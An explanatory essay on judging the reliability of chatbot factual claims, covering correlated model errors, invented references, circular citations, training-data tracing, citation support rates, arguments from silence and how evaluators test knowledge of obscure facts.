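Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They left out right answers because two accurate models will often agree simply by being right.

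| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Choosing chatbots from two developers therefore doesn't guarantee independence. A Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models, but a textual scholar would take so many shared errors as a sign of a common source.

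Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, and two unrelated models may choose the same one. The leaderboard figures therefore don't measure how much of the agreement comes from shared training. Either way, a match is weaker evidence for a user.

Models can also share errors of judgment. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed students' difficulties in 100 items from maths tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with one another was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with the consensus of human raters was only 0.52 to 0.60.

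### What a match between two models is worth

Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 200 and both are wrong on 600. On the remaining 200, only one is right, so their answers can't match. How much a match tells us then depends on how often their wrong answers coincide:

| | Wrong answers coincide 1% of the time | Wrong answers coincide 60% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Matching right answers | 200 | 200 |
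| Matching wrong answers | 6 | 360 |
| Share of matches that are right | 97% | 36% |

If the models are equally accurate, each is right on 300 questions, so an answer from either one alone has a 30 percent chance of being true. A match raises that to 97 percent in one case (a likelihood ratio of about 78), but only to 36 percent in the other (a ratio of about 1.3).

For very obscure facts, even rare matches between wrong answers make agreement much less reliable. Suppose two models are both right on only 10 of 1,000 questions and both wrong on 950. If their wrong answers match 1 percent of the time, only about half of all matching answers will be right. If their wrong answers match 60 percent of the time, fewer than 2 percent of all matching answers will be right.

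### Open questions and default answers

Two models that are both wrong are more likely to agree when their wrong answers are concentrated on a few possibilities. If they spread their wrong answers evenly over the same 100 possibilities, they will agree 1 percent of the time. But suppose each model answers "Oslo" in 77 percent of the cases where it gets a Norwegian's birthplace wrong. If their choices are otherwise unrelated, both will say Oslo in about 59 percent of the cases where both are wrong (0.77 × 0.77).

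Dissertation titles and file numbers have many possible answers and no obvious default, so they are closer to the 1 percent case. Birthplaces, nationalities, and questions with a famous but wrong answer are closer to the 60 percent case. If two chatbots attribute an unsourced quotation to Einstein, for example, their agreement is weak evidence that he said it.

Invented references seem to vary widely. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked the models to supply it. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was itself invented. When the models invented a reference for these passages, it generally differed from the printed one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the models' titles and the printed inventions averaged only 0.34,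 and the identifiers matched just 0.1 percent of the time.

When several models give the same title, that is good evidence that the paper exists. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and looked the titles up in scholarly databases. Titles that only one model gave matched a real work 16.5 percent of the time, compared with 87.4 percent for titles from two models and 95.6 percent for titles from three or more. But a title that a single model gave in at least two of three attempts was real 88.9 percent of the time, so asking a second model wasn't clearly better than asking the same model again.

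These rates may not hold for little-known papers. For most of the ten models, the median real paper named had more than 600 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in those fields. Several models have probably learned a paper that famous. Perhaps only one has learned a paper with five citations, so the others' failure to name it is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

A match on the title also doesn't confirm the other details. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, models that named a real paper with a working identifier got the journal right 97 percent of the time, but the author list right only 52 percent of the time. They typically gave the correct first author and invented the others.

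Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how often all the models in a group gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on 60 competition maths problems with whole-number answers, but it happened on 3 percent of graduate science questions with four options and 14 percent of general knowledge questions with ten. The rate was higher with ten options than with four, so the number of possible answers isn't the only factor.

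Liu explains the rate with a formula, which in simplified form is

shared error rate = P(all wrong) × sᴹ

Suppose four models are all wrong on half the questions, and each wrong model has some chance of giving the most tempting wrong answer. If that chance is 0.1, all four will give that answer on about 0.005 percent of questions. If it is 0.6, they will do so on 6.5 percent. Adding models therefore helps much less when one wrong answer is especially tempting.

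Models can agree even when there is no fact to know. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions that the models had written about made-up concepts, marking one option as correct. Answering in new sessions, the models picked the marked option 54 percent of the time, while random guessing would give 25 percent. The figure rose to 86 percent when the model writing the question had first written a paragraph about the concept, although the models answering never saw the paragraph. The marked option was often the longest, but that clue alone couldn't explain the result. These models are old now, but the experiment shows that agreement needn't come from a text that states the answer.

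### Why combining models can still help

Despite these shared errors, combining models can improve on a single model. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) compared asking one model the same question about 40 times with dividing those attempts among several models. They formed teams from 15 models and tested them on 11 question sets covering reasoning, general knowledge and specialist knowledge. They took each team's most common answer as its final answer and flagged doubtful answers using semantic entropy, which measures how widely answers spread.

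The best results came from 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models. On average, a team's accuracy was 1.3 percent higher than its best member's, and its AUROC for detecting errors was 1.8 percent higher. Compared with the median member, the gains were 3.7 and 5.6 percent. Weaker models were less useful as partners because they often disagreed with right answers, which made those answers look doubtful.

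This is compatible with the findings on correlated errors because the two studies made different comparisons. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models against random choice, while Till and colleagues compared teams against one model answering repeatedly. Two models can share far more errors than chance would produce, but fewer than one model repeats across its own answers.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that asking the same model again produces the same wrong answer 80 percent of the time, while a second model produces it 60 percent of the time. With the other numbers unchanged, a matching answer would be right 29 percent of the time if it came from the same model and 36 percent of the time if it came from the second, so the second model helps only a little.

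Stronger models share more errors with one another, yet they gained more from working in teams. Till and colleagues suggest this is because stronger models also repeat their own mistakes more consistently, which makes sampling one model repeatedly less informative and leaves more errors for other models to expose.

Majority voting can reject a correct answer about an obscure fact. If one model has learned from a local newsletter that Ellingsrud came from Bodø, four others that associate her with Bergen will outvote it. Till and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest giving more weight to models with relevant expertise. Langlois and Seignobos would draw no conclusion when several suspect statements agree against one that isn't suspect. A lone dissenting answer from a model is likewise worth checking.

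Even unanimous answers can be wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that when eight answers to a medical question all agreed, they were wrong 13 to 22 percent of the time on three tests and 79 percent of the time on a harder one. The researchers then repeated the three tests with documents that gave evidence against the answer. The majority answer changed in 14 to 27 percent of the cases where it had been wrong, but in only 3 to 6 percent of those where it had been right. An instruction to play devil's advocate, without documents, changed nothing.

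A changed answer is therefore a good reason for doubt, but most of the wrong answers did not change either. For an obscure fact, the user may have no contrary document to give the model.

### When a model wrote the source

A document that states the claim may be no better as corroboration than another chatbot's answer, because the document's author may have got the claim from a chatbot. This is becoming common, as can be seen in academic papers, where anyone can check whether a reference exists.

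Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint collections and PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical papers. They searched for each title in large scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. Any such search misses some real references, for instance because of formatting errors, so they estimated the number of invented references from the rise in missing titles since chatbots came into wide use, rather than counting every missing title.

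By August 2025, the estimated share of invented references was between 0.2 and 0.4 percent in three of the collections and 1.9 percent in SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. Together, the four collections had about 12,700 invented references a month. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 for all of 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. This is a total for the four collections, so it doesn't identify which references are invented. It also leaves out real papers cited for claims they don't contain.

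Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references, so a paper that looks sound overall may still cite something that doesn't exist. When the researchers followed 2,241 biology preprints to their published versions, 85 percent of the invented references were still there.

### How an invented reference comes to look real

Once a paper cites an invented work, Google Scholar may create an entry for it from the citation alone. Another author who searches for the title will find the entry and may cite the work too, which makes it look better established. Zhao and colleagues found that entries with citations but no real publication behind them have become much more common since 2024 in all four collections. They didn't measure how many authors these entries have misled.

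The audit has a similar weakness. It accepts a reference as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing a work with the same title. An invented reference that enough authors have copied would pass, which is one reason the estimate may be too low.

Models also train on open-access papers, so a future model may learn an invented reference from a published paper. It would then be misinformed rather than confabulating, and it would give the same reference each time it was asked. Other models trained on the same papers might agree with it. This still seems to be rare, since the models that Topaz and colleagues tested hardly ever reproduced invented references that had already been published. But many of those references may have been too recent or too infrequent for the models to learn.

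### How to spot a circle of sources

Suppose a user finds three websites that give Ellingsrud's birthplace as Bergen. Their history looks like this:

| Date | What happened | Source for "born in Bergen" |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A blogger posted a short biography | A chatbot, which the post didn't mention |
| June 2025 | An online encyclopedia added an article | The blog |
| September 2025 | A newspaper ran a profile | The encyclopedia |
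| January 2026 | The blogger added a reference to the post | The newspaper |

All three pages now cite a source, but nobody has looked at a birth record. To find circular citations, the user can check which source each page cites for her birthplace, then what that source cites. If this leads back to a page already checked, the pages are not independent. The user can also compare dates, since an archived copy of the blog from 2025 would show that the claim appeared there before the newspaper printed it.

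When pages don't cite sources, shared errors can reveal a common source. If all three sites misspell the name of Ellingsrud's assistant in the same unusual way, they probably took it from the same place. The same details in the same order would also suggest copying. Agreement on the birthplace alone is not enough to show copying, because three independent writers would also agree on it if it were true.

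A user checking a reference should look for the work itself on the publisher's website or in the journal's table of contents. A Google Scholar entry that lists citations but links to no text is not enough. The identifier is also worth checking, because identifiers on invented references often lead to unrelated papers. But a wrong identifier doesn't prove that the paper is invented. Topaz and colleagues describe a case in which a model gave the exact title of a real heart study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper.

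To corroborate the claim, the user needs a source whose author could have learned her birthplace some other way. A staff list printed in 1950 can't have come from a chatbot or from any of the three websites. If it gives her birthplace as Bodø, it is stronger evidence than all three websites, though the user should still consider where its compiler got the information.

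## Can a claim be traced to a source, and what follows if none is found?

A printed staff list is useful evidence because a user can ask who compiled it and how they knew. To judge a chatbot's claim in the same way, the user must first find out where the claim came from. But the word "source" can mean three different things. Suppose a chatbot writes that Marta Ellingsrud, the invented botanist, worked in Bergen:

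| What people call the source | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| A text in the training data | One of the two obituaries | Whether the model could have learned the claim |
| A document the chatbot found by search | A museum's web page | Whether that page supports the claim |
| A reference the model produced from memory | "Bergen Museum Yearbook, 1962, p. 14" | Nothing, until someone finds the yearbook |

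A citation to a page the chatbot opened can look the same as one it produced from memory. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 prompts to four models that could search the web. GPT-5.3 searched in response to 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in response to 825, so a user can't assume that a chatbot looked anything up. Even a chatbot that searches may add references from memory. In conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek donated to the researchers, up to about 5 percent of the cited web addresses were not among the search results.

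### Asking a model where it learned something

A user might ask the chatbot where it learned about Ellingsrud, but the reply is also generated text. Training on an obituary changes the model's weights, but normally nothing in the weights records which text caused which change. The model can still name the kind of publication where such a fact usually appears. For a botanist who worked in Bergen, "an obituary in a Bergen newspaper" would be a sensible guess, and it might be right by luck.

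*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes a way to train a model to identify the training document behind an answer by generating the document's identifier. Ordinary chatbots probably can't do this reliably, or the training would be unnecessary. Even a model trained this way could generate the wrong identifier, so someone would still have to check the document.

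The user can check the model's account by finding the publication and looking for the fact in it. If the newspaper printed that Ellingsrud worked in Bergen, the claim has support, whether or not the model learned it there.

### How to search trillions of words

The developers of a few models publish all their training text, so anyone can search it for the words of an answer. Reading through trillions of tokens for every search would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, solved this with an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. For the sentence "She lived in Bergen and worked in Bergen", the index has eight entries:

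| Position | Text from that position onwards |
|---:|---|
| 5 | and worked in Bergen |
| 8 | Bergen |
| 4 | Bergen and worked in Bergen |
| 7 | in Bergen |
| 3 | in Bergen and worked in Bergen |
| 2 | lived in Bergen and worked in Bergen |
| 1 | She lived in Bergen and worked in Bergen |
| 6 | worked in Bergen |

The two entries that start with "in Bergen" are next to each other, as are the entries for any repeated phrase. To count a phrase, the program only needs to find the first and last entries that start with it. It checks the middle of the list, works out which half contains the phrase, and repeats this on that half. (The real index sorts numbered tokens rather than words, but works the same way.) For 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes about 40 steps, and infini-gram counted a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average. The index for that collection took two days to build and filled 10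 terabytes of disk.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used infini-gram to trace the answers of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMoTrace searches everything that an OLMo model trained on, which for the largest is 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. It traces an answer in five steps:

1. Find the longest phrases in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data.
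2. Keep the phrases made of the least common tokens. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in their tests, keeps 23 phrases.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each phrase.
4. Merge phrases that overlap, and passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many words they share with the question and answer, giving more weight to rare words.

In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace found the same words in OLMo's training data. The user can then open the document to see the context, and can often follow a link to the original web page. OLMoTrace's first three steps, which are the slowest, took about 4.5 seconds per answer.

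### What a match proves

A match proves that the words were in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. For example, the phrase "worked in Bergen for forty years" in an answer about Ellingsrud might match a baker's obituary that doesn't mention Ellingsrud.

A match for "Marta Ellingsrud worked in Bergen" is much more useful because it includes her name. It shows that the model had a chance to learn the claim, and it gives the user a document to judge. The claim could still be false, because the document may be a novel or an obituary with a mistake in it.

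### Why a missing match doesn't prove invention

A model can learn a fact from one wording and state it in another. If an obituary reads "For four decades, Bergen was the centre of Ellingsrud's working life", an exact search for "Ellingsrud worked in Bergen" won't find it. The search would also fail if the obituary were in Norwegian or if the model had combined facts from two texts.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows the problem in computer code. When the researchers renamed variables in the code, OLMoTrace's method could match only the short fragments between the new names. Many documents contain such fragments, so the true source no longer ranked first. The method did well on pieces of 7 tokens, which seldom included a renamed variable, but did much worse than a rival method on pieces longer than 15 tokens.

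Infini-gram can also run a looser search for documents that contain several phrases anywhere in the text, such as "Ellingsrud" and "Bergen". A user can read those documents to see whether any states the fact in other words.

Searching for a name alone can sometimes settle whether a model learned anything about a person. If "Tveitmoen", the surname of Ellingsrud's assistant, appears nowhere in a model's complete training data under any spelling, the model can't have learned where he was born. This test is possible for few models, because most developers keep their training data private. For the other models, searching a public collection of web text shows only what their training data might have included.

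### Which texts influenced the answer?

Another approach is to estimate how the answer would change if a document had been missing from the training data. Retraining a large model without each document in turn would be impossibly expensive, so researchers use an approximation called an influence function:

score(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here d is a training document and q is the question with its answer. L measures how badly the model predicts a text, and ∇L shows how changing each weight changes L. The score is high when the changes that help the model predict the document also help it predict the answer. H, the Hessian, corrects for how these effects change as the weights move. It is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so every practical method approximates it.

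Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used a method called TrackStar to trace 5,415 facts through all 365 million passages of an 8-billion-parameter model's training text. They compared it with BM25, an ordinary text search that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. BM25 returned a passage stating the fact in its top ten results for 85 percent of the facts, compared with 52 percent for TrackStar. But when the researchers trained the model a little more on each method's top passages, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer more than 2.5 times as much as BM25's.

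Text search is therefore better for finding a passage that states a fact, while an influence method is better for finding what moved the model towards its answer. For example, the model correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa", but the most influential passage was about another man called Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may guess from the link between names and nationalities, which would make this correct answer a lucky guess.

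Tracing can also reveal correct answers missing from the answer key. TrackStar found supporting passages for 28.5 percent of the 1,592 model answers marked wrong. Many of these answers were correct, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais, where the key had only "comedian".

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether a model's knowledge of a fact depends on the sentences that state it. They trained one small model on English Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one half, unless that name was very common. The model trained on the full text knew 20.5 percent of 3,221 facts, and the share for the model trained on the filtered text was only 3.2 percentage points lower.

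That drop is small because the filtered model also got some facts right that the full model had got wrong, which offset some of its losses. The full model got about 660 facts right, and the filtered model lost 261 of them. It still got roughly 60 percent of them right without the sentences that should have taught them. Some of these answers were probably good guesses, and others may have come from wordings that the filter missed. For each fact that the filtered model lost, on average 66 percent of the ten most influential sentences named only one half of the fact and 19 percent named both halves.

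Influence methods may work better on facts that appear in few texts. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained models on made-up facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. One influence method, TRAK, found about 90 percent of the right documents when only one document taught each fact, but under 10 percent when 50 did. Adding documents that looked like the question but were about something else reduced its success to almost zero. Most other influence methods did badly throughout.

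Yu and colleagues found that the useful evidence was in a few tokens of each document, and that averaging over the whole text hid it. Changing the formula and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of right documents the methods found by 35 to 72 percentage points. *DataDignity* (2026) reports progress with a program trained to match answers with the documents that supplied their facts. Both studies used invented pages, so neither shows how well tracing works on a real obituary among hundreds of millions of other texts.

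Few users could run these methods, because they require the model's weights and its training text. The TrackStar index alone took up 87 terabytes.

### How often cited pages support the claims

When a chatbot searches the web, the user can open the pages it cites. Three studies from 2026 compared cited pages with the claims they were cited to support. All three relied mainly on language models for the comparison, and people checked a sample.

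| Study | What the researchers checked | Share that the cited page supported |
|---|---|---:|
| Amani and colleagues | All claims in answers that used search | 30–46% |
| Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance* | Sentences with a citation | 55–88% |
| Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified* | Sentences with a citation, and uncited ones just before them | 39–77% |

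The ranges differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Amani and colleagues included claims with no citation of their own, and their figure counts only support from the citation directly after a claim. Other pages cited in the same answer, and pages the chatbot found but didn't cite, supported some of the remaining claims. At least 15 to 20 percent of claims had no support in any of these pages. Those claims also scored lowest for accuracy, so they deserve the same suspicion as a closed-book answer.

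Seo and colleagues asked ten models 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums and examined 761,495 citations. About 31 percent seriously misrepresented the page, usually by attributing something to it that it didn't contain. The rate was 12 percent for a Claude Haiku model and 42 percent for GPT-5. But only 8 percent of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, such as a personal blog for a medical question, compared with 30 percent for Claude Haiku. A user therefore has to check both what the page contains and who wrote it.

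In the study by Onweller and colleagues, the links from leading models worked at least 94 percent of the time, and over 80 percent of the pages were on the right topic. The pages supported the models' claims much less often, although the scoring was strict, applying a citation to the uncited sentences before it and counting uncertain cases as unsupported. Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 reduced the share of supported claims from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4, and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

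Current models may do better than these older ones, but a working link to a relevant page is still weak evidence for an obscure detail. If a model cited a museum page about Ellingsrud's forty years in Bergen for her birthplace, the link could work and the page could be about the right person without mentioning where she was born. To confirm the birthplace, the user has to find it on the page.

### Requests for records that never existed

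A reference to an unpublished document is harder to check than a link. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. It also says that these tools always produce an answer, which is too strong now that some models often abstain.

In December 2025, Vergano reported in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that people had been looking for a *Journal of International Relief* that doesn't exist. The Library of Virginia estimated that ChatGPT had generated 15 percent of the reference questions it received by email. Only some of these questions included invented citations, so 15 percent is not the share of requests that were for imaginary records.

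Sarah Falls, who manages the library's work with researchers, told Vergano that it is much harder for staff to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. A published book leaves traces in many places, including library catalogues, publishers' lists and other people's footnotes. A letter may exist in one copy, in a box that the catalogue describes only as "correspondence, 1930–1945". To rule out such a letter, someone might have to read everything in the box and then consider whether the letter was misfiled.

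An archivist may spend a day searching for a letter that a chatbot invented in seconds, so it is reasonable to ask the person requesting it for other evidence that the letter exists. The library plans to ask researchers to check their references first and to disclose any that came from AI. It will probably also limit the time its staff spend on verification.

According to the ICRC, a reference may be untraceable because it is incomplete, because another institution holds the document, or because a chatbot made it up.

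### When a search tool covers only part of an archive

Some archives now have AI assistants that search their documents and write answers with references. Finn and Khosrowi argue in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’* that these tools can give users a false sense of completeness. An assistant can search only digitised documents, and archives tend to digitise some kinds of record before others. Scanning can also introduce errors into the text, and rewording a question may change the answer.

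Finn and Khosrowi give the example of the European Parliament's assistant, which is based on Anthropic's Claude. It used at most ten documents per answer, drawn from 75,000 checked files, or 5 percent of the archive's 1.5 million. If it finds no trace of a letter, the letter could easily be in the other 95 percent. Finn and Khosrowi want archives to state this coverage clearly and to present such tools as a way to locate documents rather than as a source of finished history.

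### The argument from silence

Historians call it an argument from silence when someone concludes that an event didn't happen because no record mentions it. The argument is only as strong as the likelihood that someone would have recorded the event, that the record would have survived, and that the search would have found it.

Suppose a chatbot claims that Bergen Museum appointed Ellingsrud in 1938. A museum would almost certainly have recorded a new appointment. If its staff registers for the 1930s are complete and indexed by name, and she isn't in them, the claim is probably false. If a fire destroyed the registers in 1944, failing to find her name there is not evidence against the claim. The lack of a source is also weak evidence if the chatbot claims only that she disliked her supervisor, since she may never have written that down.

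A claim about a particular document is simpler. If the chatbot cites her letter of appointment as file 1938/417 in a named archive, the citation implies that the letter exists and gives its location. The main question is then whether the search would have found the letter if it existed.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, used an argument from silence on a large scale. They counted a cited web address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By that test, ten models and research agents had invented between 3 and 13 percent of their addresses. Other addresses no longer worked but had archived copies, so those pages had once existed.

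Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Wayback Machine is incomplete. It probably has a copy of most pages from a large newspaper, but it may never have copied a parish history society's page about a local botanist. A missing copy is therefore good evidence that the newspaper address never existed, but poor evidence that the parish one didn't. Amani and colleagues, who classified addresses in a similar way, put the invented share at only 1 to 2 percent.

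### How much a failed search should count

How strongly a failed search suggests that a reference is invented depends on how often the search finds items that exist. Suppose a user has 1,000 references to archive documents, and half of them are real. A search that finds 90 percent of real documents will find 450 and miss 50. It will also fail to find the 500 invented ones. Of the 550 references not found, 50, or about 9 percent, are real.

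Suppose 500 documents are real and 500 are invented. If the search finds only 20 percent of the real ones, it will fail to find 400 real documents as well as the 500 invented ones. A document that the search doesn't find then has a 44 percent chance of being real, only slightly lower than the 50 percent chance before the search.

| Chance of finding a real item | Real items missed | Invented items | Chance that a missing item exists |
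|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| 50% | 250 | 500 | 33% |
| 20% | 400 | 500 | 44% |
| 5% | 475 | 500 | 49% |

The last row shows what a failed search would mean if the tool covered 5 percent of an archive and the document was equally likely to be anywhere in it.

In general, if p is the chance that the item exists before the search and f is the chance that the search would find it, the chance that it exists after a failed search is

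p(1 − f) / (1 − pf)

The starting figure of 50 percent is only an illustration. If just 5 percent of a chatbot's archive references were real, the chance that a reference is real after a failed search would be 4 percent when f is 20 percent, and about 0.5 percent when f is 90 percent. When f is 20 percent, most of the doubt comes from the chatbot's record, because the search lowers the chance only from 5 percent to 4 percent.

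For a claim about an event, f is the product of three chances: that someone recorded the event, that the record survived, and that the search would find a surviving record. If these are 90, 50 and 80 percent, f is 36 percent. If the event was 50 percent likely to have happened before the search, a failed search lowers that only to 39 percent, even though the search was fairly good.

A user can estimate how good a search is by trying it on documents known to be real. The ICRC recommends published scholarship as a guide to its archives, and the footnotes in that scholarship provide suitable examples. If the catalogue search finds 18 of 20 similar letters cited there, f is roughly 90 percent. It may be lower for a letter that no scholar has cited, because cited documents are probably easier to find.

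A second search helps most when it can find things that the first one missed. Two independent searches that each find 60 percent of real items would together miss only 16 percent, so if both found nothing, a 50 percent chance that the item exists would fall to about 14 percent. But if both use the same catalogue, neither will find a letter missing from it, and the chance may stay close to the 29 percent that one failed search leaves. Asking an archivist who knows the uncatalogued boxes would add more than searching for the same name on another website that copies the catalogue.

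Even if the archivist shows that file 1938/417 never existed, Ellingsrud may still have joined the museum in 1938. The user no longer has evidence for that date and has reason to distrust the chatbot's other file numbers, but would need the staff register to show that the date was wrong.

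## How can evaluators measure reliability on facts that are costly to check?

An archivist may need a day to check one claim about a letter, and an evaluator needs verdicts on hundreds of such claims to estimate how often a model is right about them. Obscure facts are seldom easy to look up and seldom have an answer that everyone trusts, so even a hard test such as AA-Omniscience mostly covers better-documented subjects.

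Evaluators can avoid checking every claim by asking only questions whose answers they already know, or by checking a few claims and using statistics to estimate how reliable the rest are.

### Subjects that don't exist

An evaluator can ask a model about an invented bacterium without having to look anything up, because anything the model states about it is made up. Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 invented names for *PhantomBench* by taking real names apart and recombining the pieces, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", for example. They then dropped any name that appeared in a public collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. Another model judged whether each answer was an abstention, and they counted every other answer as a hallucination.

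Of the six small models that answered the full set, Gemma 3 12B hallucinated on 73 percent of the questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 7 percent. On average, the models failed to abstain 16 percent of the time when asked whether the thing existed, but 33 percent of the time when asked what its name meant. The researchers read 64 of the abstentions and found that 17 percent contained a false claim about something related.

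A good score on invented names doesn't show that a model knows anything about real ones. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score, and Jung and Gonen found that the models with the best scores also tended to refuse more questions about real subjects. Larger models can also do worse on invented items while doing better on real ones. Llama 3 70B failed to abstain on 51 percent of questions about what invented terms meant, compared with 26 percent for the 8-billion-parameter version, but in Smith and colleagues' study of references, larger Llama models recalled far more real papers.

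The test provides some information about rare subjects. Across models and question types, abstention rates on invented names had a correlation of 0.76 with those on real names that appeared at most 15 times in the text collection, but only 0.32 with those on common names. These correlations cover only how often models declined to answer, so they don't measure how often the models' answers about rare subjects were right.

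A model may also reject an invented name just because it looks odd. *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* (Münch, Safaei and colleagues) varied how realistic the names looked. It used 200 invented bacterial names in four sets of 50: pairs of English words ("Blue Apple"), pairs of Latin words ("Corpus magnum"), a real genus with an invented species ("Escherichia phantasmus"), and an invented genus with a real species name ("Pseudobacterium coli"). The researchers asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each as limited, intermediate or extensive, and two of the three prompts also let the models answer that they had no information. The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5 percent of their answers, and the worst in about 65 percent.

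An evaluator can get more from such a test by pairing each invented name with a real but obscure one. "Escherichia phantasmus" could go with a little-studied species from the same genus, for which a specialist has supplied the answers. Suppose two models each answer questions about 100 such pairs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abstained on invented species | 98 | 95 |
| Abstained on real species | 90 | 30 |
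| Right about real species | 8 | 60 |
| Wrong about real species | 2 | 10 |

Model B can usually tell real species from invented ones, while Model A declines to answer about almost all of them. Model A would therefore look slightly better in a test that used only invented species.

The invented and real names in each pair have to look alike, or the wording will reveal which is real, as it did in several datasets used to test probes. Two raters in Jung and Gonen's study found the invented terms as plausible and specific as rare real ones, but found invented names of events, places and works less specific than real ones.

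Testing models on real species also reveals differences in accuracy that invented species can't. *Comparative Assessment of Large Language Models for Microbial Phenotype Annotation* tested more than 50 models and reports that accuracy varied widely by model and trait, and that no model was consistently best.

### Records the evaluator already holds

Some evaluators can check a model's claims against records that nobody else has. Renze did this when she audited 366 model-written anecdotes about her own life. Her records confirmed 12 anecdotes, contradicted 19 and left 335 unsettled.

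The error rate therefore depends on how the evaluator counts the unsettled scenes. It is 5 percent if only contradicted scenes count as errors and 97 percent if every unconfirmed scene does. Renze calls the higher figure a verification failure rate rather than a fabrication rate.

A language model assigned the original verdicts, and Renze settled only four points. Two models from another family each judged 60 randomly chosen days again. They agreed with the original verdicts 95 and 98 percent of the time on whether the record confirmed the scene, but only 63 and 82 percent of the time when they had to use all four of the audit's categories. Most of these disagreements were about whether a scene was an invention in a real setting or had no basis in the record. High agreement on confirmation is also easy to reach when the record confirms almost none of the scenes.

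The bigger weakness is that the models had little chance to recall anything. Their instructions contained a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day, but not Renze's records. She later gave the same instructions to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 for 60 of the days, and the record confirmed none of their 120 scenes. With relevant excerpts from her records, GPT-5.4 produced 10 confirmed scenes out of 60. The audit therefore measures how freely models invent when someone asks for a personal story, and it covers only one person.

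To measure recall, an evaluator needs private records about people who are also mentioned in public text. A museum with a complete staff register could ask a model about employees who had obituaries in local newspapers, then check the answers against the register. If no public text mentions an employee, the museum can test only whether the model abstains.

### Facts with more than one documented answer

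An answer key can mislead evaluators when sources disagree. Some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, and others give 27 August, the date of her baptism. If the key contains only one date, a model that learned the other from a real text gets the same mark as a model that made up a wrong date.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looked for disagreements like this in web pages that developers usually filter out of training data. It kept a question only if independent sources supported both answers and human reviewers approved it, which left 1,094 questions based on about 400 disagreements. It told 32 models to give every value they recalled if reputable sources disagreed, and to say so if they didn't know.

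The best model, Kimi-K3, gave both answers to 52 percent of the questions and only one to 45 percent. It failed on 2 percent, either by giving neither answer or by adding a wrong one. On an ordinary test with one accepted answer, many of the 45 percent would have counted as right or wrong depending on which answer was in the key. Models gave both answers more often when more documents supported the less common one.

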